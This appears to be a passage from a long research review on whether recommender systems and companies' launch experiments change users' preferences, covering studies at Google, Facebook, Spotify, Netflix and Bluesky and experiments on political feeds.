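The live-streaming result is the hardest to explain without some change in users, since Li and colleagues built the system to deepen relationships. Yet the number of people who sent gifts each week rose by only 5.37%. If gifts made up all the revenue, the average giver spent about 32% more. Some viewers may have grown more attached to particular streamers. The system may also have become better at showing existing big spenders the streamers they were already inclined to pay.

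## Launch experiments: engineers as the long-run optimizer

A company can pursue later rewards even if all its models are myopic. Engineers decide which user responses the models predict and how much each prediction counts. They try alternatives on real users for a week or more, then keep the version with the best results. If those results include how many people come back, a version that brings more people back will tend to win, whatever else it does to them. Kuaishou, for example, left seven-day retention out of OneRec's reward but used it to judge the system. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this process is an outer loop that could reveal an incentive that training hides from the models.

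### One cycle of tuning

Suppose a video app ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and follows, and its engineers want people to open the app on more days. The models don't predict which weights will achieve that, so the engineers have to test different ones. Wu and colleagues report that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou have used formulas like this and automated the search for good weights. YouTube did the same, using Bayesian optimization, before it launched the Learned Ranking Function.

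*Bayesian optimization* fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which weights to try next, favoring those whose predicted results are good or very uncertain. If comment weights of 1, 5 and 9 led to 4.00, 4.06 and 4.03 days of use per week, the next trial might use 6. The *cross-entropy method*, another standard technique, draws many sets of weights at random, keeps the best few and draws the next batch near those. If 100 comment weights average 4 and the best ten average 6, the next hundred will average about 6.

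Neither method needs a model of the user. Either could show that a higher weight on comments brings people back, even with no information on whether they enjoy the discussions or have fallen into the habit of checking for replies.

People usually make the final decision about whether to launch a system. When Wu and colleagues tested the first version of the Learned Ranking Function, the 95% confidence interval for its gain ran from 0.04% to 0.38%, and YouTube launched it. The team also used live experiments to set the new system's weights on secondary objectives, so engineers kept adjusting the system through experiments after the long-horizon learner took over.

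### What a short test can miss

Those tests lasted about a week, and users may change more slowly than that. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) describes an experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many ads almost 35 million listeners heard over 21 months. The effect on listening was three times as large as a month-long test would have found. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* reports that, by the end, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2%, mostly because people listened on fewer days or stopped altogether. But *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the effect of showing more ads on LinkedIn over three months appeared at once.

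A short test can even favor a change that later drives people away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model each user as an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item, the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p. Otherwise the deliberate self decides, and it stops once it has seen enough. If it has a probability q of wanting more after each item, the expected session length is

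1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term counts the items the deliberate self wants, and the second counts the unwanted items that follow. Suppose q is 0.9, each wanted item is worth 1.5, and the time spent on each item, wanted or not, would have been worth 1 to the user elsewhere.

| Chance of carrying on impulsively (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
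|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

In the last case the deliberate self does better by staying away, so the user quits. If users took a month to realize this, a two-week test of session length would favor the version they eventually quit. Their tastes stay the same throughout, so neither the longer sessions nor the quitting would be a sign that their preferences had changed.

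Companies can measure longer-term effects with a *holdout*, a small group of users who don't get the changes that everyone else gets. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, describes one at Facebook, which runs thousands of A/B tests every day and has kept a random 0.5% of users free of ads since 2013. In 2022, the researchers used real payments to find out how much money 53,166 users would need in return for giving up Facebook for a month. The figure was $31.04 for people who saw ads and $31.95 for those who didn't, not a statistically significant difference, although people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on the site. The published version, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), suggests that either the ads bother people little or benefits such as discovering products offset the annoyance.

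An engineer who judged the ads by time spent would therefore see a large loss, while one who judged them by how much people value Facebook would see almost none. But the holdout can't show whether nine years of ads changed anyone, because the two groups still see different feeds, so the gap in time spent combines any lasting change in users with their reaction to the ads they currently see.

### How Google separated learning from the direct effect

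Google's search advertising team solved this problem by showing both groups the same thing. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they measured *ads blindness*, a learned decline in people's willingness to click on ads, and its opposite, *ads sightedness*.

They first tried to extract the learned change from long A/B tests. It was usually much smaller than the treatment's direct effect, and small shifts in the direct effect, caused by the season or updates to other software, could hide it. They found it "basically impossible" to adjust for these shifts with a statistical model, so they redesigned the experiment.

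The first design adds a *post-period*. After one group has seen the new ads for months, both groups see identical ads. The new ads no longer have a direct effect, so any remaining difference between the groups comes from what they saw before. The drawback is that the result arrives only after the treatment ends.

The second design gives results while the experiment is still running. One group sees the new ads every day. A second group sees them too, but Google picks new members for it each day from a large pool of people who normally see the old ads. On each day, both groups see the same kind of ads, and only their histories differ. Suppose people with the old ads click on 10 of every 100, newcomers to the new ads click on 9, and people who have had the new ads for three months click on 8.5. An ordinary A/B test would find a drop of 1.5 clicks per 100 ads. The comparison with newcomers shows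 that 1 of those clicks is the direct effect of the new ads and 0.5 is learned.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along the curve

learned change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

with the same learning rate k for all ten. According to the full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were. Good ads made people more willing to click later, and poor ads made them less willing.

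The measurements are averages over groups of many browser cookies, so a change in which cookies remained could look like a change in individuals. Hohnhold and colleagues considered a bias towards long-lived cookies and thought it unlikely, since it wouldn't explain why ad quality predicted the results so well. They also found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks each user brought to Google.

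This is strong evidence that a company's choice of items changed its users, though it probably changed only their beliefs. People learned whether Google's ads were worth their attention, which doesn't require wanting different products.

Companies have since looked for easier methods. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) estimates learning from an ordinary A/B test by tracking how the gap between the groups changes over time. If a new design raises clicks by 5% on the first day and 2% two weeks later, the method attributes the 3-point fall to learning. This assumes that the direct effect stays the same, an assumption Hohnhold and colleagues had found unreliable.

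### What Google did with the measurement

Each of these studies took about three months, too long for routine decisions. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore built simple models that predict the learned change from quality measures available in the short term, and used the models to define a long-term metric for judging experiments. In 2011, Google also changed its search ad auction to account for each ad's long-term effect.

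Slides that Google (2023) disclosed in the US government's antitrust case give the idea as a formula:

long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − "blindness" cost

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click and the predicted click rate is 2%, so the ad is worth $20 per thousand showings. If a thousand showings also reduce later ad revenue by $25, the long-term value is −$5, and Google would do better not to show the ad. The click predictor can remain myopic because the second term, here the $25 loss, stands in for V(s′), the value of the user's later state. According to the slides, "We set reserves to maximize long term revenue", where a reserve is the minimum an ad must reach to appear. Engineers typically adjusted the terms by hand and checked the result in long experiments. They also searched through possible auctions in simulation.

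One set of changes, called Melting Pot, raised the reserves and sharply reduced the number of ads. Revenue per thousand fell steeply at first and recovered after several weeks, while total revenue took several months to recover. If Google had judged the changes on one week of revenue, it would have rejected them. People also made about 0.4% more searches. Google gave up revenue and got it back partly because users changed, which is the trade a long-horizon learner would make.

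Google also halved the number of search ads on phones, in several steps over about two years. It introduced one of these steps to an additional 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks, and people who got it earlier clicked on a larger share of ads than those who got it later. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* guesses that searches must have risen by 50% to 70% for revenue not to fall, because half as many ads with an 18% higher click rate would get only 59% as many clicks. But this estimate combines the click rate from one step with the total reduction from all of them, and it assumes that the price per click stayed the same, though removing the weakest ads could have raised it.

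Google measured how its choices changed users, then used that measurement to optimize. This led it to show fewer and better ads, because poor ads were making users less valuable to the company. The same method would favor changing users in harmful ways if that raised long-term revenue.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-known launch was meant to change what users did. Comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the service, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would promote interaction between friends and family, and said this would be better for people's well-being than passively watching videos. The company called its new metric "meaningful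 social interactions", or MSI.

Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff had just over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how feedback affects a person's later behavior, even if every model in the feed predicted only the next response.

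Facebook gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment, message or reshare. It then multiplied the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Before that multiplication, a post with one like and one long, angry comment would get 31 points, more than a post with 25 likes. Merril and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017.

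Facebook tested three strengths of the new metric on some users before the launch. Further tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Facebook had predicted, but Metz reports that an internal note seen by CNN lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the metrics that rose.

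Staff soon reported side effects. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Researchers found that misinformation and "toxicity" were unusually common among reshared posts. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed and other publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. One Polish political party estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

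Most of this evidence concerns what publishers and parties supplied and what the feed promoted. It doesn't show that readers came to want more outrage. The closest it comes is an employee's comment that their own mother had become polarized.

Facebook kept adjusting the formula, often in response to usage. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was mixing MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase the number of sessions.

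Safety concerns led to other changes. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the boost it gave civic and health posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version, but according to a staff memo, Facebook would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Staff also planned to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from 1.5 to zero around October 2020.

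This history partly supports the argument that the company acts as the optimizer, because engagement metrics limited which fixes could launch even after staff had documented the harm. It is weaker evidence that the company was working out how to change readers. A former employee told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook hadn't understood how the change might backfire.

### How closely this resembles population-based training

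In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, population-based training led myopic learners to give up immediate reward for more reward later. A launch process has some of the features that produced this result.

Users normally stay in the same arm of an A/B test, so their behavior on the last day partly reflects what that arm showed them earlier. Even a metric measured only on that day can therefore reward an arm for having changed them. When Google redraws its test groups daily, the later benefit of a change in users goes to another arm instead, as in context swapping. A company that chose between versions using only such groups would largely avoid rewarding versions for changing users.

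Sometimes each arm also learns from its own users. On YouTube, Wu and colleagues trained the production model and many experimental ones at the same time, each on data from its own recommendations. They used small slices of traffic, such as 1%. When all arms share one training log, each model also learns from users the other arms have influenced.

The comparison is weaker on how many models compete and how often winners are copied. Krueger and colleagues used up to 1,000 learners in the prisoner's dilemma and could copy winners at every step. If each model in a launch experiment needs its own 1% of traffic, at most 100 can run side by side, and week-long tests allow at most 52 rounds a year.

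Each decision also provides little information. Choosing one of n variants provides at most log₂(n) bits, so a yes-or-no launch provides at most 1 bit and picking the best of 1,000 variants provides at most about 10. Setting eight ranking weights to one of 16 levels each takes 32 bits, or at least four 1,000-variant tests. Setting each of the Learned Ranking Function's 10,000 parameters to one of two values would take at least about 1,000 such tests. Noise reduces the information further, since the variant that appears best may have won by chance. Thousands of daily tests provide more information in total, but they are presumably spread over many unrelated parts of a product.

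Launch decisions alone are therefore enough to find a better number of ads or a better weight on comments, but not a detailed strategy for changing particular kinds of people. However, engineers may propose variants based on an existing theory of what brings users back, rather than at random. A single yes-or-no decision can also launch a long-horizon learner, which then gets far more information from its own training data.

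### Selecting against changes in users

Unlike an automated tuner, people can reject a version even if it has the best numbers. In the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray and former Meta employee Ravi Iyer describe the signals platforms use besides engagement. For instance, YouTube asks viewers whether a video was informative, inspiring or misleading, and Facebook has asked whether a post was "good for the world". Engineers train models to predict the answers and add the predictions to the ranking score. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Two platforms that Stray doesn't name said that they, like Facebook, had reduced the weight of engagement for political or civic posts.

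These signals can also help the business. In 2019 Facebook ran an experiment that removed the quality terms from some users' feeds, and those users eventually used Facebook less. But Iyer says the benefit of keeping the terms took two years to appear, and that it is hard to persuade a team to accept worse numbers now for better ones later. Iyer also says engagement terms still dominate ranking.

Surveys don't fully remove the incentive to change what people want. Someone who has come to like sensational videos may rate them highly. A company that selects for good ratings could therefore still favor a version of its recommender that shifts tastes towards whatever the company can easily supply. Surveys work better against clickbait, which people click on and then regret.

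Some recent work tries to improve the launch metric. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Huawei, that uses a test of 7 to 14 days to estimate how users' behavior will settle and how many users will leave. It fits curves to the two trends and extends them into the future. The researchers tried it on 14 days of real click records, to which they added the simulated effects of placing ads between streams. On average, the ads raised clicks by 0.32 in the first week and by only 0.02 in the long run. A standard test would have approved the ads, but once the method counted the people who would leave, it estimated a change of −0.70 in clicks over users' remaining time on the service.

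A company that used this metric would reject features that drive people away. It would also favor features that make people stay, whether through better recommendations, stronger habits or new tastes, because the metric measures only how long they stay and how often they click.

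## Experiments on what users choose and like

Visits and clicks can rise whether or not users' tastes have changed, so researchers who want to detect a change in taste must also measure something else. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes a loop in which what users engage with affects what the recommender shows them. That affects what they think, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, which in turn affects what they engage with next.

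Stray and colleagues found some support for each link. Bots programmed to watch one type of video are recommended more of it. When Facebook changed the emotional tone of some people's feeds, the emotions in their own posts changed too. People also engage somewhat more with information they already agree with. But the effects tended to be small or depend on context, and the studies measured the three variables too differently for their results to be combined to show a loop. No study of real users had tested all three links together.

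The first link depends on the recommender, while the other two depend mainly on human psychology. Like the retraining loop, this process can occur without any incentive to change users.

### Telling a new taste from a new menu

Suppose a music service adds folk songs to the recommendations of a randomly chosen group for a month, and the group plays more folk than a control group does. This could happen for at least five reasons, which lead to different behavior later.

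| Why the group plays more folk | Once both groups get the same recommendations | In the search box | Ratings of folk songs they have never heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability: folk was on the page | Stops | No change | No change |
| Information: they found a good singer | Continues for that singer | They look for that singer | No change |
| Familiarity: they like songs they know | Continues for those songs | They look for those songs | No change |
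| Habit: they put on a folk playlist at breakfast | Continues at breakfast for a while | Little change | No change |
| Taste: they like folk more than before | Continues across singers | They look for new folk | Higher |

The rows can overlap, because users who get used to a style may come to like it. Whether a habit has become compulsive is a separate question.

If the difference between the groups persists after the month ends, that rules out availability as the explanation only if both groups then get the same recommendations. A personalized service may keep offering folk to the treated group because of what they played during the month. Google avoided this problem in its research on ads by showing identical ads to people with different histories.

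Choices made outside the recommender are informative because a person who types a search has to want something before the service offers it. But these choices may reflect new information rather than a new taste. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models users who learn about similar items from the ones they try, so someone who enjoyed *John Wick* may watch the sequel without any recommendation. Repeat plays are also weak evidence of a new taste, because listeners tend to like familiar music more and play it more often, according to research cited in *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), a study of the streaming service Deezer. The best evidence of a new taste would be that people seek out unfamiliar items of the same kind, or like them more.

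### Ratings that follow the system's rating

The most direct experiments on liking took place in a laboratory. For *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues asked people to rate television programs immediately after watching them. Participants also saw a rating that appeared to come from a recommender, and their own ratings moved towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. The effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the system's rating. It also depended on how reliable the system seemed, which suggests that people were not just repeating the last number they had seen.

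People may have enjoyed the programs more when they expected to, or they may have deferred to the system when choosing a number. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and colleagues found that graphical displays of the system's rating reduced the bias without removing it. Part of the effect came from the match between the system's scale and the one people used to answer, so at least some of it reflects how people fill in a rating scale. A rating given right after a program also can't show whether the viewer would choose a similar one next month.

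Anchored ratings can also affect later recommendations, because the system learns from them. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* reports that correcting the ratings afterwards works badly, probably because the effect of anchoring varies so much between people and items. But the error doesn't necessarily grow. Suppose a viewer would normally give a type of program 3 stars, and each star the system predicts above that adds 0.3 to the viewer's rating. A mistaken prediction of 4 leads to a rating of 3.3. If the system then predicts 3.3 for the next program of this type, the viewer gives it 3.09, and the error keeps shrinking.

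### What availability can do alone

On a real platform, a post's position has a large effect on how many comments it gets. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, studied the largest politics community on Reddit and used a published copy of the code to reconstruct each post's ranking score. Two posts with almost equal scores can be otherwise similar, but one has to appear above the other. Moehring compared such posts and estimated that moving from second place to first gets a post 43.6% more comments.

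Moehring then built a model in which users' tastes never change and a post's position affects only whether they see it. Under a personalized ranking that maximized engagement, the simulated users engaged with a narrower range of publishers, and more often with publishers similar to those they had engaged with before. In Chaney and colleagues' simulations, too, users' behavior changed without any change in their tastes.

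The same problem affects experiments that compare users while their recommendations still differ. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix showed certain categories of titles, such as series or unscripted shows, more often for five weeks. The experiment had eight groups of about a million users each. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a control group kept an old version of Netflix's recommender while other users got every update released during the test. The paper describes the effects as "stable and persistent", but this means they lasted while the treatment continued.

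### Podcasts at Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at Spotify that tested whether personalized podcast recommendations change the variety of what people listen to. The experiment measured both what users chose outside the recommendations and how they behaved after the recommendations stopped. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on Spotify saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's Home page. For about half of them, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

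Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9%. The share of users who tried a podcast rose from 4.8% to about 6.5%, and this accounts for the whole increase. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have tried one anyway streamed slightly less.

Holtz and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is 0 for someone who listens to only one category and about 0.69 for someone who divides their listening equally between two. Among people who streamed anything, entropy averaged 0.62 in the control group and was about 11% lower with personalized recommendations. Listeners also became more different from one another. Some of the drop in entropy may come from how creators label podcasts. Listening to a single show with four category labels counts as listening split equally among four categories, so recommending shows with fewer labels would lower entropy even if people's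 listening was no narrower.

Effects also appeared outside the Home page, in places such as search and users' own libraries.

| Effect of personalization | From the Home page | From elsewhere in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Streams per user | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Entropy among people who streamed there | −17.7% | −3.3% |

Holtz and colleagues interpret the effects elsewhere in the app as a sign that personalized recommendations could affect preferences. But Spotify hid the row of suggestions as soon as a user had streamed or followed any podcast, so a listener who wanted another episode of a show they had just discovered might well go to their library or search for it. They could do this simply because they now knew about the show or had become familiar with it, and the experiment doesn't distinguish either explanation from a new taste.

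After the two weeks, the effects shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues followed users for another two and a half months, during which the two groups saw almost the same number of podcast suggestions on the Home page. The fading suggests that most of the difference came from availability. However, Spotify gave everyone the personalized row in late May, about four weeks after the test, so the control group could have caught up from then on. The experiment is also a weak test of whether years of personalized recommendations change tastes, because it lasted only two weeks, the suggestions never changed, and most people ignored them.

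Evidence from shopping is harder to interpret. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at the retailer Wayfair in which 95% of customers got its usual recommendations and 5% got popular products. The usual recommendations increased the variety of searches and sales across customers as a whole. The effect on searches is more interesting than the effect on sales, because customers decide what to search for. But searches could become more varied simply because different customers had learned about different products.

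### Rewarding a recommender for new interests

Google researchers have trained a recommender to find new interests for users. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021), Chen, Wang and colleagues modified the REINFORCE system that Google had developed for YouTube and tested their changes on an unnamed platform with billions of users. They sorted items into 10,000 topics. If a user engaged with an item on a topic for the first time in at least seven days, the recommender got four times the usual reward.

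In a six-week live test, users who got this version engaged with more topics each week than the control group, and the gap grew over time. They also returned to the platform on more days. Another version, designed to increase variety without rewarding successful discoveries, did not significantly improve the company's main measure of user enjoyment, so showing people a wider mix was not enough to produce the gain.

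The interests may not have been new to users, so this may not be a case of a long-horizon learner widening people's interests because its reward favored doing so, although it looks like one. Chen and colleagues define a discovery as an interest previously unknown to the recommender, even if the user had held it for years. In their logs, 19% of cases qualified for the extra reward under the seven-day rule, compared with 12% under a rule covering a full year. More than a third of the seven-day "discoveries" were therefore topics the same person had engaged with in the past year.

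The gap may have grown because users became more curious, or because the recommender learned about more of their interests and served them better. The treatment continued throughout the six weeks, and Chen and colleagues do not report comparing the two groups afterward on the same recommender, so they provide no evidence of a lasting change in interests.

In *Value of Exploration*, a later paper from Google, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find no effect on engagement, or a negative one. They instead measured how exploration affects the pool of content from which the recommender chooses. If exploration gives more good videos an audience, users can benefit without any change in what they like.

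According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems*, one smaller experiment combined personalization with nudges towards exploration and found a residual change in users' profiles. However, a profile is mostly a summary of past behavior, so it could change because someone had become familiar with a few new items.

### A sleep reminder on a short-video app

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of what happens after a treatment ends. It analyzes a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for 10% of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped the boost for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

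Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the treated users got a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The treated group's use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. then rose by 14.75%, and its total use by 2.18%. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six more weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

This persistence is not good evidence that users changed, because the two groups did not return to the same recommendations. For eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group's feeds contained relatively more videos about games, anime and sports, and fewer about books and cars. Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders had revealed an existing but unmet demand for celebrity videos, and that the recommender responded by offering more of them and more related content.

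To test this, they separated what the feed offered from how people responded:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The control group's feeds contained an average of 17.47 game videos a day, and users played 6.51 of them, or about 37%. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group got about 18.66 and played 7.08. If the treated group had also played 37%, it would have played 6.95, so more than three quarters of the increase came from the larger number of recommendations. The recommender wasn't responsible for all of the extra recommendations, though, because people who keep scrolling also get more videos.

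The share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, so users were also responding differently. The changes in what the feed offered were largest in categories related to celebrities, but the rise in the share played was not, as it should have been if the celebrity videos had worked as advertising. Luo and colleagues think it more likely that the recommender got better at picking individual videos within each category. They also found no effect on live streams, which are outside the short-video feed. This is consistent with people not having become more attached to the app in general.

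The explanation fits much of the data but leaves some doubts. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.58% in the weeks after the campaign, compared with 3.89% for games, which is surprising if the algorithm had mainly learned that people wanted celebrities. The effect on night use also outlasted the effect on total use, which would fit a habit of staying up later. Luo and colleagues regard habit as unlikely because it would not explain the change in the mix of videos, but habit and what the recommender learned could both have contributed. The platform could have separated the two effects by giving both groups the same feed for some time after the campaign.

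The experiment is still good evidence for the first link in Stray and colleagues' loop, because a brief change in what people saw affected their recommendations for weeks. It is only weak evidence that people's tastes changed. The campaign aimed to reduce night use, so its effect is not evidence that the recommender had planned to keep people awake.

### Narrowing and self-selection

Much of the other evidence on narrowing tastes comes from records of ordinary use. Holtz and colleagues cite research on Spotify that found the music people chose for themselves was more varied than the music the algorithm suggested. People who broadened their listening over time did so by relying less on the algorithm.

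Listeners decide for themselves how much to rely on recommendations, so if their tastes broaden as they rely on them less, the algorithm was not necessarily limiting them before. Someone may start searching for music because they have already become curious about new genres. *Familiarizing with Music* combines Deezer's listening records with a survey and finds that people's stated interest in unfamiliar music is related to how they discover it. A comparison of heavy and light users of recommendations would therefore partly compare people who already differed in curiosity.

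### An experiment on the whole loop

Stray and colleagues suggest how researchers could test all three links on one platform, using the same measures throughout. Their example is a video service suspected of pushing people towards violent extremism. First, a browser extension would engage with extra relevant videos in the background while researchers tracked how the recommendations changed. Second, researchers would alter what people see and survey them before and after. Third, they would observe what the same people then choose to engage with. Each experiment might last six months and would need enough participants to detect effects that build up slowly or occur in only a few people.

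Showing people more extreme content would be hard to justify, so Stray and colleagues suggest that perhaps researchers should only make feeds less extreme. An experiment with folk music would raise fewer ethical problems. Researchers could add folk music to some people's feeds for six months, ask everyone to rate folk songs they had never heard, and then give both groups the same recommendations while tracking their searches. To also test Russell's claim, they could assign some groups to a myopic recommender and others to a long-horizon one, then compare how far tastes changed and how many immediate plays each system lost by changing them.

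## Experiments on political feeds

Russell's best-known example of a profitable change in users is a shift towards political extremes. Since 2020, researchers have run several large experiments in which they changed the feeds of randomly chosen users and then surveyed their political attitudes.

Most of these experiments measure *affective polarization*, which is how much people dislike the opposing party compared with their own. Participants usually rate each party or its supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. Affective polarization differs somewhat from what Russell describes, because a person can come to loathe the other party without changing their mind about taxes or immigration. Only some of the experiments also measured opinions on issues.

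### What engagement ranking shows people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Twitter's algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them, so ranking by engagement was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

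The journal version of the paper (2025) adds that posts chosen by the algorithm tended to make users feel better about their own side. But users reported these feelings right after reading each post, and the paper leaves open whether the algorithm has lasting effects on attitudes.

A more recent experiment ran for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of toxic posts and very frequent posters.

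The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the reverse-chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. However, they did not post, like or share significantly differently from the other groups. The researchers built this feed to select posts for predicted engagement, so the result shows that such a feed can change how people see politics even if nobody designed it to.

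### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiments found no effect on attitudes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran them with outside academics during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a reverse-chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual algorithm (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

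Removing the algorithm changed how long people spent on the platform and what they saw there. According to University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, people who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average US user, while those who lost it spent 37% more. The second group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the first. Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Even so, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, polarization over issues or political knowledge.

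Related experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that reducing content from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes among 23,377 users. One was ideological extremity, which is closer to Russell's claim than affective polarization is. The latest paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports that removing about 70% of the content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation also had no measurable effect on attitudes. The average user saw little of this content to begin with, so the reduction may have changed few of the posts they saw.

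UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that the participants were volunteers, that 12 of the paper's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and that Meta controlled the measuring instruments. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. But the project's independent evaluator had called the arrangement "independence by permission".

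Researchers also dispute what the Facebook experiment compared. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the study, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group's feed therefore changed midway, which Guess and colleagues did not report.

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower under the algorithm than in the reverse-chronological feed. Using a different dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes. If the changes caused all of that drop, and it applied equally to the control group throughout the study, then without them the share of untrustworthy content would have been only about 22% lower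 under the algorithm (1 − 0.591 / 0.76). This figure is rough because the studies define untrustworthy content differently and their periods do not match exactly.

The dispute mainly concerns how Facebook's ordinary algorithm affects misinformation. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because the two groups saw different content and still gave similar answers. But the experiment cannot rule out that the ordinary algorithm, without the emergency changes, would have affected attitudes more.

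Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, objects to calling these results "no effect". In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, he reads them as showing an effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations. The experiments reduced a participant's exposure to political content by about 15% for a month and a half, while friends and family kept their usual feeds. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. At 20 times, an effect of 0.03 would become 0.6, more than half of the 1.1 standard deviations by which affective polarization in the United States has grown in 40 years.

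Cunningham doubts that the true effect is that large. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar increase.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Later experiments changed more specific kinds of content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to rearrange feeds on X without the company's involvement. When a participant opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

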